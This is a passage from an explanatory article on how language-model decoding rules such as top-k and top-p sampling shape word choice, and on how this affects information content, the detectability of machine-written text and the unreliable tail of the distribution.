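| 100 heads | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 1 | 6.5 × 10⁻²³ | 0.74 |
| 60 heads and 40 tails | 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 0.08 | 0.97 |

The sequence of 100 heads is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads. But only one sequence has 100 heads, and so many have 60 that their combined probability is 8 per cent.

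The entropy of one flip is 0.97 bits, the same as the average surprisal per flip of a sequence with 60 heads. The typical set contains every sequence whose average surprisal is within some tolerance of the entropy:

| s(x₁, …, xₙ) / n − H | < ε

Here s is the surprisal of the whole sequence, n is its length, H is the entropy and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.06 bits, the typical set for 100 flips contains every sequence with 50 to 70 heads, and the coin produces one of these about 97 per cent of the time. This share approaches 100 per cent as sequences get longer, however small the tolerance. The sequence of 100 heads averages only 0.74 bits per flip, so it lies outside the set.

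Greedy decoding applied to this coin would produce heads on all 100 flips. Human writing resembles an ordinary run of flips, in which less probable outcomes occur about as often as their probabilities predict. A writer can produce text that is far from the most probable without avoiding predictable words, just as the coin lands on tails without avoiding heads. The third statement in the argument can therefore be true whatever people's reasons for writing.

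This also clarifies what Holtzman's team predicted about larger models. A larger model may give more accurate probabilities, but its single most probable text can still be dull, just as knowing the coin's odds exactly doesn't make 100 heads a normal result. That is a reason not to search for the most probable text, but it doesn't imply that text sampled from a larger model will be dull.

### The expected amount of information

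Meister and colleagues draw on uniform information density to make a stronger claim than the coin example requires. They propose that each word in natural text carries about as much information as a reader would expect at that point, so its surprisal is close to the entropy of the next-token distribution. They call such text locally typical.

In the milk example from earlier sections, the surprisal of *glass* is 1.06 bits below the entropy, and that of *bowl* is only 0.26 above it. *Bowl* is therefore the most typical next word, although *glass* is the most probable. The most probable word can also be the most typical, as it is after "The capital of France is". There, the surprisal of "Paris" is 0.79 bits below the entropy and that of each wrong capital is about 9 above it, so "Paris" is by far the most typical. In their account, a less predictable word is preferable only where several words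 would do, and they built a sampling rule on this idea.

Their evidence comes from human-written text for three tasks. At each position, they subtracted the entropy from the surprisal of the word the writer had used, and found that the differences clustered around zero. Entropy is average surprisal, so the differences would average zero for any text that matched the model's probabilities, including a run of coin flips. Only the narrowness of the cluster supports the claim that individual words stay close to the expected amount of information.

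The same four researchers apply the idea to whole texts in *On the probability–quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022). They propose that text seems human when its total information is close to the entropy of natural language, because much more makes it hard to process and much less makes it boring. They found preliminary support in readers' ratings. For language models, the typical set is only an analogy, though a useful one. As the researchers point out, its mathematics assumes a process that never ends and whose statistics stay the same, whereas a model's text stops at an end token and each prediction can depend on everything before it.

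### Informative to whom?

The fourth statement in the argument is that text built from probable tokens tells its readers less. This doesn't follow from low surprisal alone, because surprisal doesn't measure meaning. Weaver warned in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* that, in Shannon's theory, a message full of meaning and one of pure nonsense can contain equal amounts of information.

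Random noise carries the most information. If a program picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, each token carries 15.6 bits, more than four times the 3.6 bits per token in human web text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) plots the entropy of several texts that begin with "The cat", and the entropy rises well above its normal range when the text turns to gibberish.

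A word's surprisal also depends on the predictor. For a large model trained on text about Bhutan, "Thimphu" may have a surprisal near zero after "The capital of Bhutan is", but a reader who didn't know the answer still learns something from it. The most probable token is therefore often the most useful one in answers to factual questions. Conversely, a name in recent news that every reader expects may have high surprisal for a model whose training data ended last year.

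Utting and colleagues list studies in which surprisal calculated by a language model predicted people's eye movements and reading times. Model surprisal is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a reader's surprise in general, but a poor one when the model knows much more or much less than the reader.

### A matter of degree

The argument applies with very different force to different decoding rules. The perplexities that Holtzman's team measured with GPT-2 Large can be compared directly with that of human text:

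| Text | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.9 | 2.8 |
| Human writing | 12.4 | 3.6 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.8 | 3.8 |
| Pure sampling | 22.7 | 4.5 |

Greedy decoding and beam search produce text with about a sixth as much information per token as human writing. Top-k sampling at 40 also produces text with less information per token than human writing, and a lower temperature widens the gap. But top-p at 0.95 and top-k at 640 both produce text slightly more surprising than human writing, so they don't make this model's text too predictable on average.

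However, two texts can have the same average for different reasons. Top-p at 0.95 still rules out some words that people use, and it may make up the difference with words that people wouldn't have chosen. GPT-2 Large is also a small model by current standards, and its pure samples were much more surprising than human text. If a model's pure samples already match human text, the same setting would make its output less surprising than human text. The table is therefore evidence against tight settings such as k = 40, but it doesn't show that p = 0.95 is right for other models.

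### If sampling is already typical, why change it?

Pure sampling draws each word from the model's own probabilities, so nearly all the long texts it produces lie in the model's typical set. Ahmed and Singh propose a decoding method that steers text towards the typical set, which they describe as paradoxical because pure sampling already draws from that set. The explanation is that the model's typical set differs from that of human writing, because small errors in the model's probabilities can add up over a long text to a large difference in entropy.

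If the model were perfect, pure sampling would match the distribution of human writing exactly, and any truncation that removed a token people use would make the text less like human writing. The information-content argument would then count against every such setting of top-k and top-p, without relying on Grice. When the model is imperfect, truncation can bring its text closer to human writing, even though it excludes some words people use, if enough of what it removes is error.

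## How often do people choose words that truncation would forbid?

Researchers have tested in two ways how much of what truncation removes is error. Some compare generated text as a whole with human text, and others count the tokens in human text that a truncation rule would have excluded.

### Comparing generated and human text

Holtzman and colleagues made the best-known comparison of whole texts, using the GPT-2 Large passages described earlier. The 762-million-parameter model generated 5,000 passages for each decoding rule, each continuing the opening of a web page from outside its training data. The team measured the passages' perplexity, how much they resembled one another, and how often they ended in a repeating loop.

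They used Self-BLEU to measure how similar the generated passages were. BLEU, a machine-translation metric, reflects how many short word sequences a text shares with a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the other passages in the same batch as references, so a higher score means the passages are more alike. The team scored 1,000 passages, each against the other 4,999 in its batch. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of two or more tokens repeated at least three times.

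| Text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Passages ending in a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 8.86 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| Temperature 0.9, no truncation | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
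| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

Holtzman's team judged decoding methods by how closely their text matched the human values. Greedy decoding was furthest from them, with nearly three in four passages ending in a loop. Top-k at 40 rarely looped, but its passages were more predictable and more alike than human ones. At k = 640 or p = 0.95, all three measures came close to the human values. Pure sampling produced passages that were more varied than human writing and looped slightly less, and it overused rare words a little. In this experiment, loose truncation corrected that excess variety, but tight truncation made the text too uniform.

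Later base models, which developers train only to predict text, have the same excess as GPT-2. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) had 19 base models with up to 72 billion parameters continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs without truncation. The models' average surprisal was higher on their own text than on human text, and the gap widened as the text got longer. For articles and stories, the gap was hardly smaller in larger models.

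Lowering the temperature narrowed the gap, but it also raised the log loss, because the models then gave less probability to the words people had used. Log loss can't be used to evaluate truncation, because a forbidden token has zero probability and therefore infinite surprisal, so a single one makes the average for the whole text infinite. The alternative is to count the forbidden tokens.

### Counting forbidden tokens

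Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) came close to measuring this in *GLTR*. They ranked every word in 150 human-written and 150 machine-written articles by the probability GPT-2 gave it. Words outside the top 100 were 2.41 times as frequent in the human articles, and people used them even where the next word was fairly predictable for the model. But a third of the machine-written articles came from top-k sampling at 40 and another third from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, so low-ranked words were bound to be rare in them.

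Garcés Arias and colleagues avoid this problem by counting in human text alone. Their exclusion rate is the share of a text's tokens that a truncation rule would have forbidden:

R = (1/T) × Σ 1[xₜ ∉ Aₜ]

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, xₜ is the writer's token at position t, and Aₜ is the truncation set at that position given the preceding tokens. The bracket equals 1 if xₜ is outside Aₜ and 0 otherwise.

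Suppose 20 people complete "She poured the milk into the". Ten write *glass*, four *bowl*, two *cup*, two *jug*, one *saucer* and one *sink*. Top-k with k = 3 permits only *glass*, *bowl* and *cup*, so it forbids four of the 20 choices, or 20 per cent. Top-p at 0.9 forbids only *saucer* and *sink*, which are two of the 20 choices, or 10 per cent.

The researchers applied the formula to 5,261 human texts (1,947 passages of fiction, 2,000 news reports and 1,314 Wikipedia articles). The five open models ranged from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to Falcon 2, with 11 billion. The table gives the exclusion rates in per cent, averaged over the models.

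| Rule | Fiction | News | Encyclopedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (greedy) | 49.5 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| k = 5 | 25.0 | 22.5 | 27.4 | 25.0 |
| k = 10 | 18.1 | 15.7 | 20.4 | 18.1 |
| k = 50 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 8.1 |
| k = 100 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| p = 0.8 | 15.0 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 15.6 |
| p = 0.9 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| p = 0.95 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

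People chose the model's most probable token about half the time and one of its top five about three-quarters of the time. Some of their other choices were very far down the model's list, so in the encyclopedia articles the median rank of a writer's token was 1.8 but the mean was 155.

Top-k excludes more of people's word choices in encyclopedia articles than in other genres, which the researchers attribute to specialised vocabulary. Top-p handles these articles better because it widens its set where many words are possible. It excludes slightly more word choices in news than in the other genres.

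The models had probably seen many of the books and Wikipedia articles during training, which would make the writers' words look more predictable than they were. So the researchers also tested a Wikinews report that none of the models could have seen, on the United States' capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. With k = 10, the exclusion rate was 24.6 per cent under GPT-2 XL and 14.8 per cent under Qwen2-7B, compared with an average of 15.7 per cent for news. One report is too little evidence to establish whether the main figures understate exclusion, or by how much.

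### From tokens to sentences

An exclusion rate of 8 per cent per token can rule out most sentences, because a sentence contains many tokens. Each token has a 92 per cent chance of being permitted, so if exclusions were independent, all 20 tokens of a typical human sentence would be permitted with probability 0.92²⁰, or about 0.19. A model using top-k at 50 or top-p at 0.9 would then be unable to produce about four in five such sentences word for word. By the same calculation, 45 per cent of the sentences would remain possible at p = 0.95, and only 2 per cent at k = 10.

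Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that exclusions may not be independent. If half of all sentences had an exclusion rate of 16 per cent and the other half had none, the average would still be 8 per cent, but about 52 per cent of sentences would remain possible under truncation. Some clustering is likely, because technical passages contain more unusual words than routine ones.

The calculation also concerns exact wording, so one forbidden adverb makes a sentence impossible to generate, even if the model could write it with a different adverb.

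### What an accurate model would exclude

In the milk example, the 20 people chose each word exactly as often as the model predicted. Top-k excluded 20 per cent of their choices and top-p 10 per cent, because the two rules remove those shares of the probability. In general, if a model's probabilities are accurate, the expected share of human choices that truncation excludes is 1 − m, where m is the average probability mass retained.

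The measured rates are close to this. The figures below come from a second run over the same texts with a slightly different set-up, so some exclusion rates differ a little from those above.

| Rule | Probability removed (%) | Human tokens excluded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 18 | 18.8 |
| k = 50 | 8 | 8.1 |
| p = 0.6 | 28 | 29.6 |
| p = 0.9 | 8 | 8.8 |
| p = 0.95 | 4 | 4.7 |

An exclusion rate of 8 or 9 per cent at p = 0.9 is roughly what we should expect when truncation removes 8 per cent of the probability, so it doesn't show that people write in ways the model fails to predict.

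The match counts against one defence of truncation, the argument by Holtzman's team that models give the tail as a whole too much probability. If half of the 8 per cent that top-p removes were excess, people would choose forbidden tokens only about 4 per cent of the time, but they chose them at least as often as the models predicted. Even at p = 0.99, which removes at most 1 per cent of the probability, people used a forbidden token 0.8 per cent of the time.

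But Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that a model can give the tail the right total probability and still favour the wrong words in it. Pure sampling would then use rare words about as often as people do, but less aptly. Their test also gives the model a human-written context at every step, whereas a model generating text has to build on its own earlier words.

Other accuracy tests also mostly show that base models predict human text well. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) checked Pythia and Qwen base models on web text from August 2026. The average gap between the probability each model gave its top token and how often that token was correct was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. When they tried to correct the full distributions of 45 models, log loss fell by less than 0.34 per cent. This suggests the distributions had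 little error, though a better correction might have found more.

In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) ran Meta's OPT models over 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and recorded how often the top-p set contained the writer's token. At p = 0.9 it did so less than 90 per cent of the time, and larger models did slightly worse. The models were most overconfident where their entropy was lowest, especially where the writer had used a function word such as *of* or *that*. This fits Hewitt's example of "My name", where top-p keeps *is* and removes *was*. The shortfall was larger than in the later test by Garcés Arias and colleagues, perhaps partly because isolated sentences give a model little context.

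Improving an accurate model hardly changes how much top-p excludes. GPT-2 XL and Qwen2-7B are very different in quality, yet at p = 0.9 top-p excluded 9.2 per cent of human tokens with both. Top-k usually excludes less with a better model, because the model ranks the token the writer chose higher.

As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, even a model that ignored the context and always predicted each token's overall frequency would have accurate probabilities in this sense. Top-p at 0.9 would still exclude just under 10 per cent of human tokens, but the excluded tokens would include every rare word in the language. The overall rate is therefore a poor measure of the harm to a text, which depends on which words are lost.

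### Which words are lost

Garcés Arias and colleagues compared content words with function words in a separate test of three GPT-2 models (124 to 774 million parameters). They took 200 passages from each genre, used software to label each word's part of speech, and counted each token separately when GPT-2 split a word into several. Top-k sampling with k = 10 would have excluded 42.4 per cent of the tokens in content words (nouns, names, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and numerals), but only 12.0 per cent of those in function words. The excluded share was 3.3 to 3.8 times as high for content words as for function words in every combination of model and genre.

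| Word class | Pieces excluded at k = 10 (%) |
|---|---|
| Adverbs | 54.5 |
| Verbs | 52.5 |
| Adjectives | 52.2 |
| Numerals | 47.7 |
| Names | 35.4 |
| Other nouns | 35.2 |
| Conjunctions such as *because* | 26.0 |
| Particles such as *not* | 6.7 |

Raising k to 50 reduced the rates to 24.4 per cent for content words and 2.7 per cent for function words. This recovered more than three-quarters of the lost function-word pieces but less than half of the content-word pieces. Larger models lost fewer content words. In news, the rate at k = 10 fell from 40.5 per cent for the smallest GPT-2 model to 32.5 per cent for the largest. These figures therefore probably overstate the losses under current models.

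Truncation would exclude more content words than function words even if the model were accurate. English has only a few hundred function words, and writers use them constantly, so they tend to rank near the top. Tens of thousands of content words share the remaining places. The analysis doesn't control for word frequency, so content words may be excluded just because many of them are rare.

The test covered only top-k. Top-p at 0.9 removes at most 10 per cent of the probability at any position, so under an accurate model it would exclude at most 10 per cent of a text's tokens. If content words made up half the text and accounted for all the excluded tokens, at most 20 per cent of content words would be excluded, less than half the rate measured for top-k at 10.

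The low rate for names is surprising, since a name is often the most informative word in a sentence. The rate is probably low partly because a name that has already appeared in an article is easy to predict, as are the later pieces of a name after the first.

The high rate for numerals matters more, because numbers seldom have synonyms. If truncation excludes the number of people who attended a meeting, the sentence must give a different number or none. The exclusion rate gives this loss the same weight as the loss of a replaceable adverb.

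## Why can software spot text that readers take for human?

Readers judge a passage by whether it makes sense, and a passage with too few unusual words can still make sense. Software can measure the shortage of unusual words by checking the probability a language model gives to each of hundreds of words.

In principle, such a test can be almost conclusive. Suppose someone has the model, the prompt and the sampling setting that supposedly produced a 192-token passage. Top-k at 50 excludes about 8 per cent of the tokens people write, so a human passage of that length should contain about 15 excluded tokens. Even one shows that the passage didn't come from that setting. If exclusions were independent, the chance that a human passage contained none would be 0.92¹⁹², or about one in nine million. Real detectors seldom know the model, the prompt and the setting, so they use averages to look for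 the same shortage of unlikely tokens.

### Readers and software in the GPT-2 era

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) tested people and software on passages from GPT-2 Large, then a state-of-the-art model. They generated the passages using pure sampling, top-k at 40 and top-p at 0.96, starting each passage with one word of human text. For each sampling rule, they paired 250,000 generated passages with 250,000 passages of human web text and discarded any shorter than 192 tokens. They trained a copy of BERT, a Google language model often used to classify text, to tell the two kinds apart.

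The team first recruited paid online workers, who did no better than chance. It then recruited university students and walked them through ten examples. Each student saw the first 16 tokens of a passage, guessed whether a person had written it, and guessed again as the excerpt grew to 192 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at full length; random guessing would score 50.

| Rule | BERT classifier (%) | Students (%) |
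|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 40 | 88 | 64 |
| Top-p, p = 0.96 | 81 | 77 |
| Pure sampling | 79 | 71 |

Top-k text was the easiest for the software to detect and the hardest for the students. The software result is solid because it rests on thousands of test passages, but the students gave only 74 to 87 ratings of machine text per sampling rule, so gaps of six or seven points could be chance. Ippolito's team treated top-p and pure sampling as equally hard for readers to detect, so truncation at p = 0.96 didn't make the text more convincing. The gap between pure sampling and top-k is hardly more certain. The team suspected that top-p would produce more convincing text only at a much lower p, and predicted that this would leave the same statistical traces as top-k.

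Students recognised machine text by its mistakes, such as a passage that drifted off topic or one that called Atlanta the information hub of the nation's capital. Truncation makes such mistakes rarer, because many of them begin with an unlikely word. But it leaves an excess of common words, which can't be seen in any single sentence. A simple classifier that counted how often each token occurred, ignoring order, identified 79 per cent of passages correctly for top-k but only about 60 per cent for the other two sampling rules. The 500 most common tokens made up 80 per cent of top-k's choices for the first generated token. For human writing and the other two rules, it took at least 1,100 tokens to reach that share.

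Part of this signal came from the experiment's design. In a second set of passages, GPT-2 had no human-written word to start from, so every top-k passage opened with one of the same 40 tokens. A classifier could label about 90 per cent of passages correctly from their first two tokens. Starting each passage with one human-written word cut this to about 65 per cent.

The classifiers also depended heavily on the sampling rule used to generate their training examples. One trained on top-k text was right only 44 per cent of the time on pure samples, and one trained on pure samples was right 48 per cent of the time on top-k text, both worse than guessing. Top-k overuses common words, while pure sampling from GPT-2 slightly overuses rare ones, as Holtzman's team found. This is a likely reason for the errors, because a classifier that treats common words as a sign of machine text will tend to label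 a pure sample human. The classifier trained on top-p text was right 78 to 81 per cent of the time on all three kinds of text.

### Detection from two numbers

Garcés Arias and colleagues tested whether far simpler classifiers would work on a far larger collection. Six open models continued the openings of 5,261 human texts under 59 decoding settings, producing 1,862,394 machine texts. The classifiers received only two numbers about each text.

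One number is predictability, the average log probability that a separate model, OPT-2.7B, gives to the text's tokens. The other is lexical diversity, which falls when a text repeats short sequences of words:

D = 100 × U₂ × U₃ × U₄

Uₙ is the number of different n-word sequences in the text divided by the total number. The sentence "The rain fell and the rain fell and the wind rose" has ten two-word sequences, nine three-word sequences and eight four-word sequences, with six different ones at each length. Its score is 100 × 0.6 × 0.67 × 0.75, or 30. The human texts averaged 94.

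The team trained classifiers for every combination of model, genre and setting, and scored them by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It has a simpler meaning:

AUC = P(a random machine text scores higher than a random human text)

The classifier's score is its estimate of how likely a machine is to have written the text. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in five of the six possible machine-human pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

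The mean AUC across the 59 settings was between 0.968 and 0.974, depending on the type of classifier. Only 12 of those settings used top-k or top-p, and the rest included beam search, which produces very repetitive text and reached 0.997. Top-p averaged 0.956 and top-k 0.948, so text from these two rules was still easy to detect.

Looser truncation mostly made the text harder to detect. For top-p, the AUC fell from 0.978 at p = 0.6 to 0.935 at p = 0.95. For top-k, it fell from 0.988 at k = 1, which is greedy decoding, to 0.924 at k = 15. It then rose to 0.955 at k = 50, which doesn't fit the idea that text gets easier to detect as more words are forbidden.

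The labels on these settings may also be misleading, because the researchers generated the texts with a standard software library and kept its default settings, which can add truncation. According to *Generation*, a page in Hugging Face's documentation for the transformers library, top-k is 50 unless the user or the model's configuration file changes it. A run labelled p = 0.95 may therefore have applied top-k at 50 as well. In the story opening with 100 equally likely tokens, p = 0.95 alone would keep 95 of them, but the two rules together keep at most 50. Even a run at a temperature of 1 with no stated truncation may not have been pure sampling. Configuration files differ between models, so the defaults also complicate comparisons such as the finding that text from Llama 3.1 was the easiest to detect and text from Falcon 2 the hardest.

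### From old models to new ones

If truncation leaves a trace that doesn't depend on the model, a classifier trained on one model's text should work on another's. Garcés Arias and colleagues trained a classifier only on text from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, and tested it on five newer open models. Its mean AUC was 0.949, against 0.950 for classifiers trained on each newer model's own text. In this experiment, they kept all continuations of the same opening together in either the training set or the test set. In the main experiment, continuations of the same opening could appear in both, which may have made detection look a little easier.

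So text from a 2019 model and text from much stronger ones differ from human writing in similar ways. That fits the truncation account, but the training texts came from 53 settings, 41 of which used beam search or contrastive search. Contrastive search picks among the k most probable tokens but penalises candidates that would lead to repetition. The classifier may therefore have learned mainly from repetition or other effects of those methods. The researchers say they can't yet separate the contributions of exclusion, selection and repetition.

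They tested the link to exclusion more directly by applying sampling rules from outside the original collection to GPT-2 XL and Qwen2-7B, each rule on its own, without inherited defaults. Some of the rules keep every token above a minimum probability, and so forbade fewer human words than top-p at 0.9 does. If exclusion makes text detectable, their text should be harder to detect.

Among the sampling rules tested on Qwen2-7B, those that excluded fewer human tokens always had a lower AUC. The rule that excluded the fewest, 4.1 per cent against 9.2 per cent for top-p, lowered the AUC by 0.14 with one type of classifier and 0.16 with another. Locally typical sampling excluded as many human tokens as top-p and gave nearly the same AUC.

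The results for GPT-2 XL were mixed. The rule that excluded the fewest human tokens, 6.1 per cent against 9.2, raised the AUC by 0.011 with a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, but lowered it by 0.105 with logistic regression, which separates the two groups by a single straight line. This may be because GPT-2's tail contains more error, so a looser rule can make its text more surprising than human writing. A random forest can learn that texts on either side of the human range come from a machine, but logistic regression can't. If this explanation is right, the exclusion rate predicts detectability only while the text is more predictable than human writing.

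### Surprise compared with expectation

Other detectors need no training examples, because they compare how surprising a text is with how surprising it should be. One of the best known, Binoculars, takes the average surprisal of a text's tokens under one model and divides it by the average surprisal expected if a related model had chosen each token. If the two models were identical, the expected surprisal would be the entropy of the next-token distribution.

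The milk example shows why truncation lowers this ratio. Its full distribution has an entropy of 2.06 bits. Tokens drawn by pure sampling have the same average surprisal, so their ratio averages 1, as it would for a writer whose choices matched the model's probabilities. Tokens sampled with top-p at 0.9 average 1.81 bits, for a ratio of 0.88, and those sampled with top-k at 3 average 1.62 bits, for a ratio of 0.79. Greedy decoding always writes *glass*, at 1 bit, for a ratio of 0.49.

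The ratio can miss even severe truncation. For the story opening with 100 equally likely tokens, it stays at 1 under top-k sampling with k = 10, because the ten tokens that remain are as surprising as the ninety removed. Someone could notice the truncation only by collecting many openings and seeing the same ten tokens.

*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports how much sampling settings affect detection. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida took 2,000 human texts in 11 domains and had Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, write a counterpart to each under 37 sampling settings. They gave Binoculars the best possible conditions by using Llama-3.2-3B as one of its two models. The table lists Binoculars' AUC at some of the truncation settings.

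| Rule | AUC |
|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 0.996 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.973 |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 0.992 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.954 |
| Top-k, k = 100 | 0.919 |
| Top-k, k = 1,000 | 0.636 |

Binoculars separated tightly truncated text from human writing almost perfectly, but did only a little better than guessing on text sampled with k = 1,000. Lower temperatures also made text easier to detect, with an AUC of 0.993 at temperature 0.5 and 0.945 at 0.9. *RAID* found that several kinds of detector did substantially better on greedy text than on randomly sampled text.

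Above a temperature of 1, the AUC dropped to nearly zero, which means Binoculars still separated human from generated text well but with the labels reversed. The generated text had become more surprising than human writing, so its ratio rose above the human values and Binoculars scored it as more human. Much of this text was nonsense that a reader would reject immediately. Binoculars assumes that machine text is less surprising than human text, which holds for tight truncation but not for every way of sampling.

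Across the settings, the average entropy of the model's predictions along the generated text predicted the AUC best, with a correlation of −0.91 for Binoculars. A correlation of −1 means that one quantity falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 means no linear relation. The text's perplexity predicted the AUC less well, at −0.46. Texts were therefore easiest to detect when they led the model into passages where the next word was nearly certain. Truncation removes individual words and also leads the model into such passages.

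### False alarms

A detector's success also depends on the human writing it has to recognise. Dubois and colleagues trained a classifier on text from all 37 settings, and it was right at least 95 per cent of the time at every setting. When they replaced the human texts in the test with news articles from a different collection, its average accuracy fell to 72 per cent. The classifier had evidently learned some features specific to the human texts it was trained on. The same problem could affect the results of Garcés Arias and colleagues, who drew their human texts from only three collections.

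A detector with a high AUC can also raise many false alarms, because AUC covers every possible threshold and a user has to choose one. Suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.97 and its scores for human and machine texts follow bell curves of equal width. If the user sets the threshold to flag 1 per cent of human texts, the detector catches about 63 per cent of machine texts. Among 1,000 essays, of which 50 are machine-written, it would flag about 32 of the machine-written essays and about 10 of the 950 human ones, so nearly a quarter of the flagged essays would be false alarms. Dubois and colleagues warn against using detectors as the only basis for punishing anyone, especially students.

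### Detectability and quality

Garcés Arias and colleagues found no clear relationship between readers' ratings of a text and its estimated probability of being machine-written. They used 300 quality ratings on a five-point scale from *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025), and the rank correlation was 0.097, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. If truncation made text both detectable and worse to read, the correlation should have been negative.

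Beam search was the easiest method to detect and had the lowest mean rating, 2.00, compared with 3.26 for human writing. Readers preferred top-p and top-k text to text from contrastive search, which averaged 2.30. Yet some contrastive search settings were among the hardest to detect, with an AUC as low as 0.53. Text can match human writing in average predictability and diversity and still read badly.

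Classifiers can also flag texts with opposite faults. Given the opening of an article about an army officer, one model under beam search listed his command of the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th battalions of the same regiment. Another model under contrastive search produced broken words and scrambled spellings. The classifier put the probability of machine authorship at 1.00 for the list and 0.88 for the scrambled text. The list is predictable, which is the fault critics find in truncation, while the scrambled text is incoherent, which truncation is meant to prevent.

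## Why not sample from the whole distribution?

Errors that are rare at each step become almost certain over a whole text. Suppose a model puts 2 per cent of its probability, at every step, on tokens that make no sense in the context. That 2 per cent might be spread over 50,000 tokens, each with a probability of one in 2.5 million. Pure sampling still picks one of them about once in 50 draws. The chance that a text of 200 tokens contains none is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8 per cent. The table gives this chance, in per cent, for other rates and lengths.

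| Probability on nonsense at each step | 50 tokens | 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36 | 1.8 | almost 0 |
| 0.2% | 90 | 67 | 14 |
| 0.02% | 99 | 96 | 82 |

If the nonsensical tokens are the least probable, top-p at 0.9 removes them all, along with sensible tokens whose combined probability is at most 8 per cent.

The calculation matters only if a bad token makes the text after it worse. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue a news story about stranded whales. Under pure sampling, it wrote that a Holden, an Australian make of car, had swept more than 50,000 sea creatures into the sea. It then reported a migration of the "umidauda", an invented word that seems to name a bird. Each oddity became part of the context for the next sentence.

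### The unreliable tail

Holtzman's team blamed what they called the unreliable tail, the tens of thousands of candidates that each have a low probability. They argued that the model gives these candidates too much probability in total.

In the counts by Garcés Arias and colleagues, 0.8 per cent of human tokens fell outside top-p at 0.99. The model gives that tail at most 1 per cent of its probability, so it oversamples the tail by at most about 0.2 percentage points on average. But if all of that excess were nonsense, only 14 per cent of 1,000-token texts would contain none of it. An error too small to show up clearly in counts of human tokens could therefore still spoil most long texts. The error rate could also be higher, because a model can give the tail the right total probability and still favour the wrong words within it.

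### Smoothing

Hewitt offers a reason why the tail contains nonsense. He treats a model's prediction as a mixture of two distributions:

P(v) = λ × P\*(v) + (1 − λ) × Q(v)

Here P\* is the true distribution of what people write in that context, Q is close to uniform over the whole vocabulary, and λ is near 1.

The idea comes from n-gram models, an older kind of language model. A 5-gram model counts which words followed each sequence of four words in its training text. Most words never followed a given sequence, so they get zero probability, and a single such word in new text makes the log loss infinite. Engineers avoid this by smoothing, for example by taking 99 per cent of each prediction from the counts and 1 per cent from a uniform distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, every word then has a probability of at least one in 5 million. Smoothing adds at most 0.015 bits to the loss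 on each word that the counts predict, and limits the loss on any other word to about 22 bits.

Smoothing makes a model better at scoring text but worse at generating it. Hewitt shows a passage from a smoothed 5-gram model that begins as a medical description and turns into a string of unrelated words, including "Volvo" and "prostate". This happens because one word drawn from the uniform part of the smoothed distribution creates a four-word sequence that never occurred in training. The model then has no counts for what follows, so it draws the next word from the uniform part alone.

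Hewitt argues that training has an effect similar to smoothing on modern neural models, though nobody smooths them deliberately. The penalty when a word comes next grows without limit as the probability the model gave it approaches zero, so a model does better in training if it leaves a little probability on any word that might be right. Developers also tend to show a large model each training text only once, so each update uses unfamiliar text, which favors giving some probability to unexpected words.

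On this account, truncation tries to undo the smoothing by guessing which words have a true probability above zero. Any guess can fail in two ways, and Hewitt combines them in one measure:

cost = a × (true probability of the words removed) + b × (probability left on words nobody would write)

The information-content argument is about the loss of variety, which a weights, and the defence of truncation is about the risk of nonsense, which b weights. Someone who cares only about variety will reject truncation, and someone who cares only about avoiding nonsense will accept a very small truncation set.

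The smoothing account also underlies Hewitt's objection that top-p removes good words. If smoothing accounts for at most a fifth of the probability and is spread evenly over 50,000 words, it adds at most four in a million to each word's probability, so a word with a probability of 4 per cent must be one that people use. He designed a rule called eta-sampling to keep such words.

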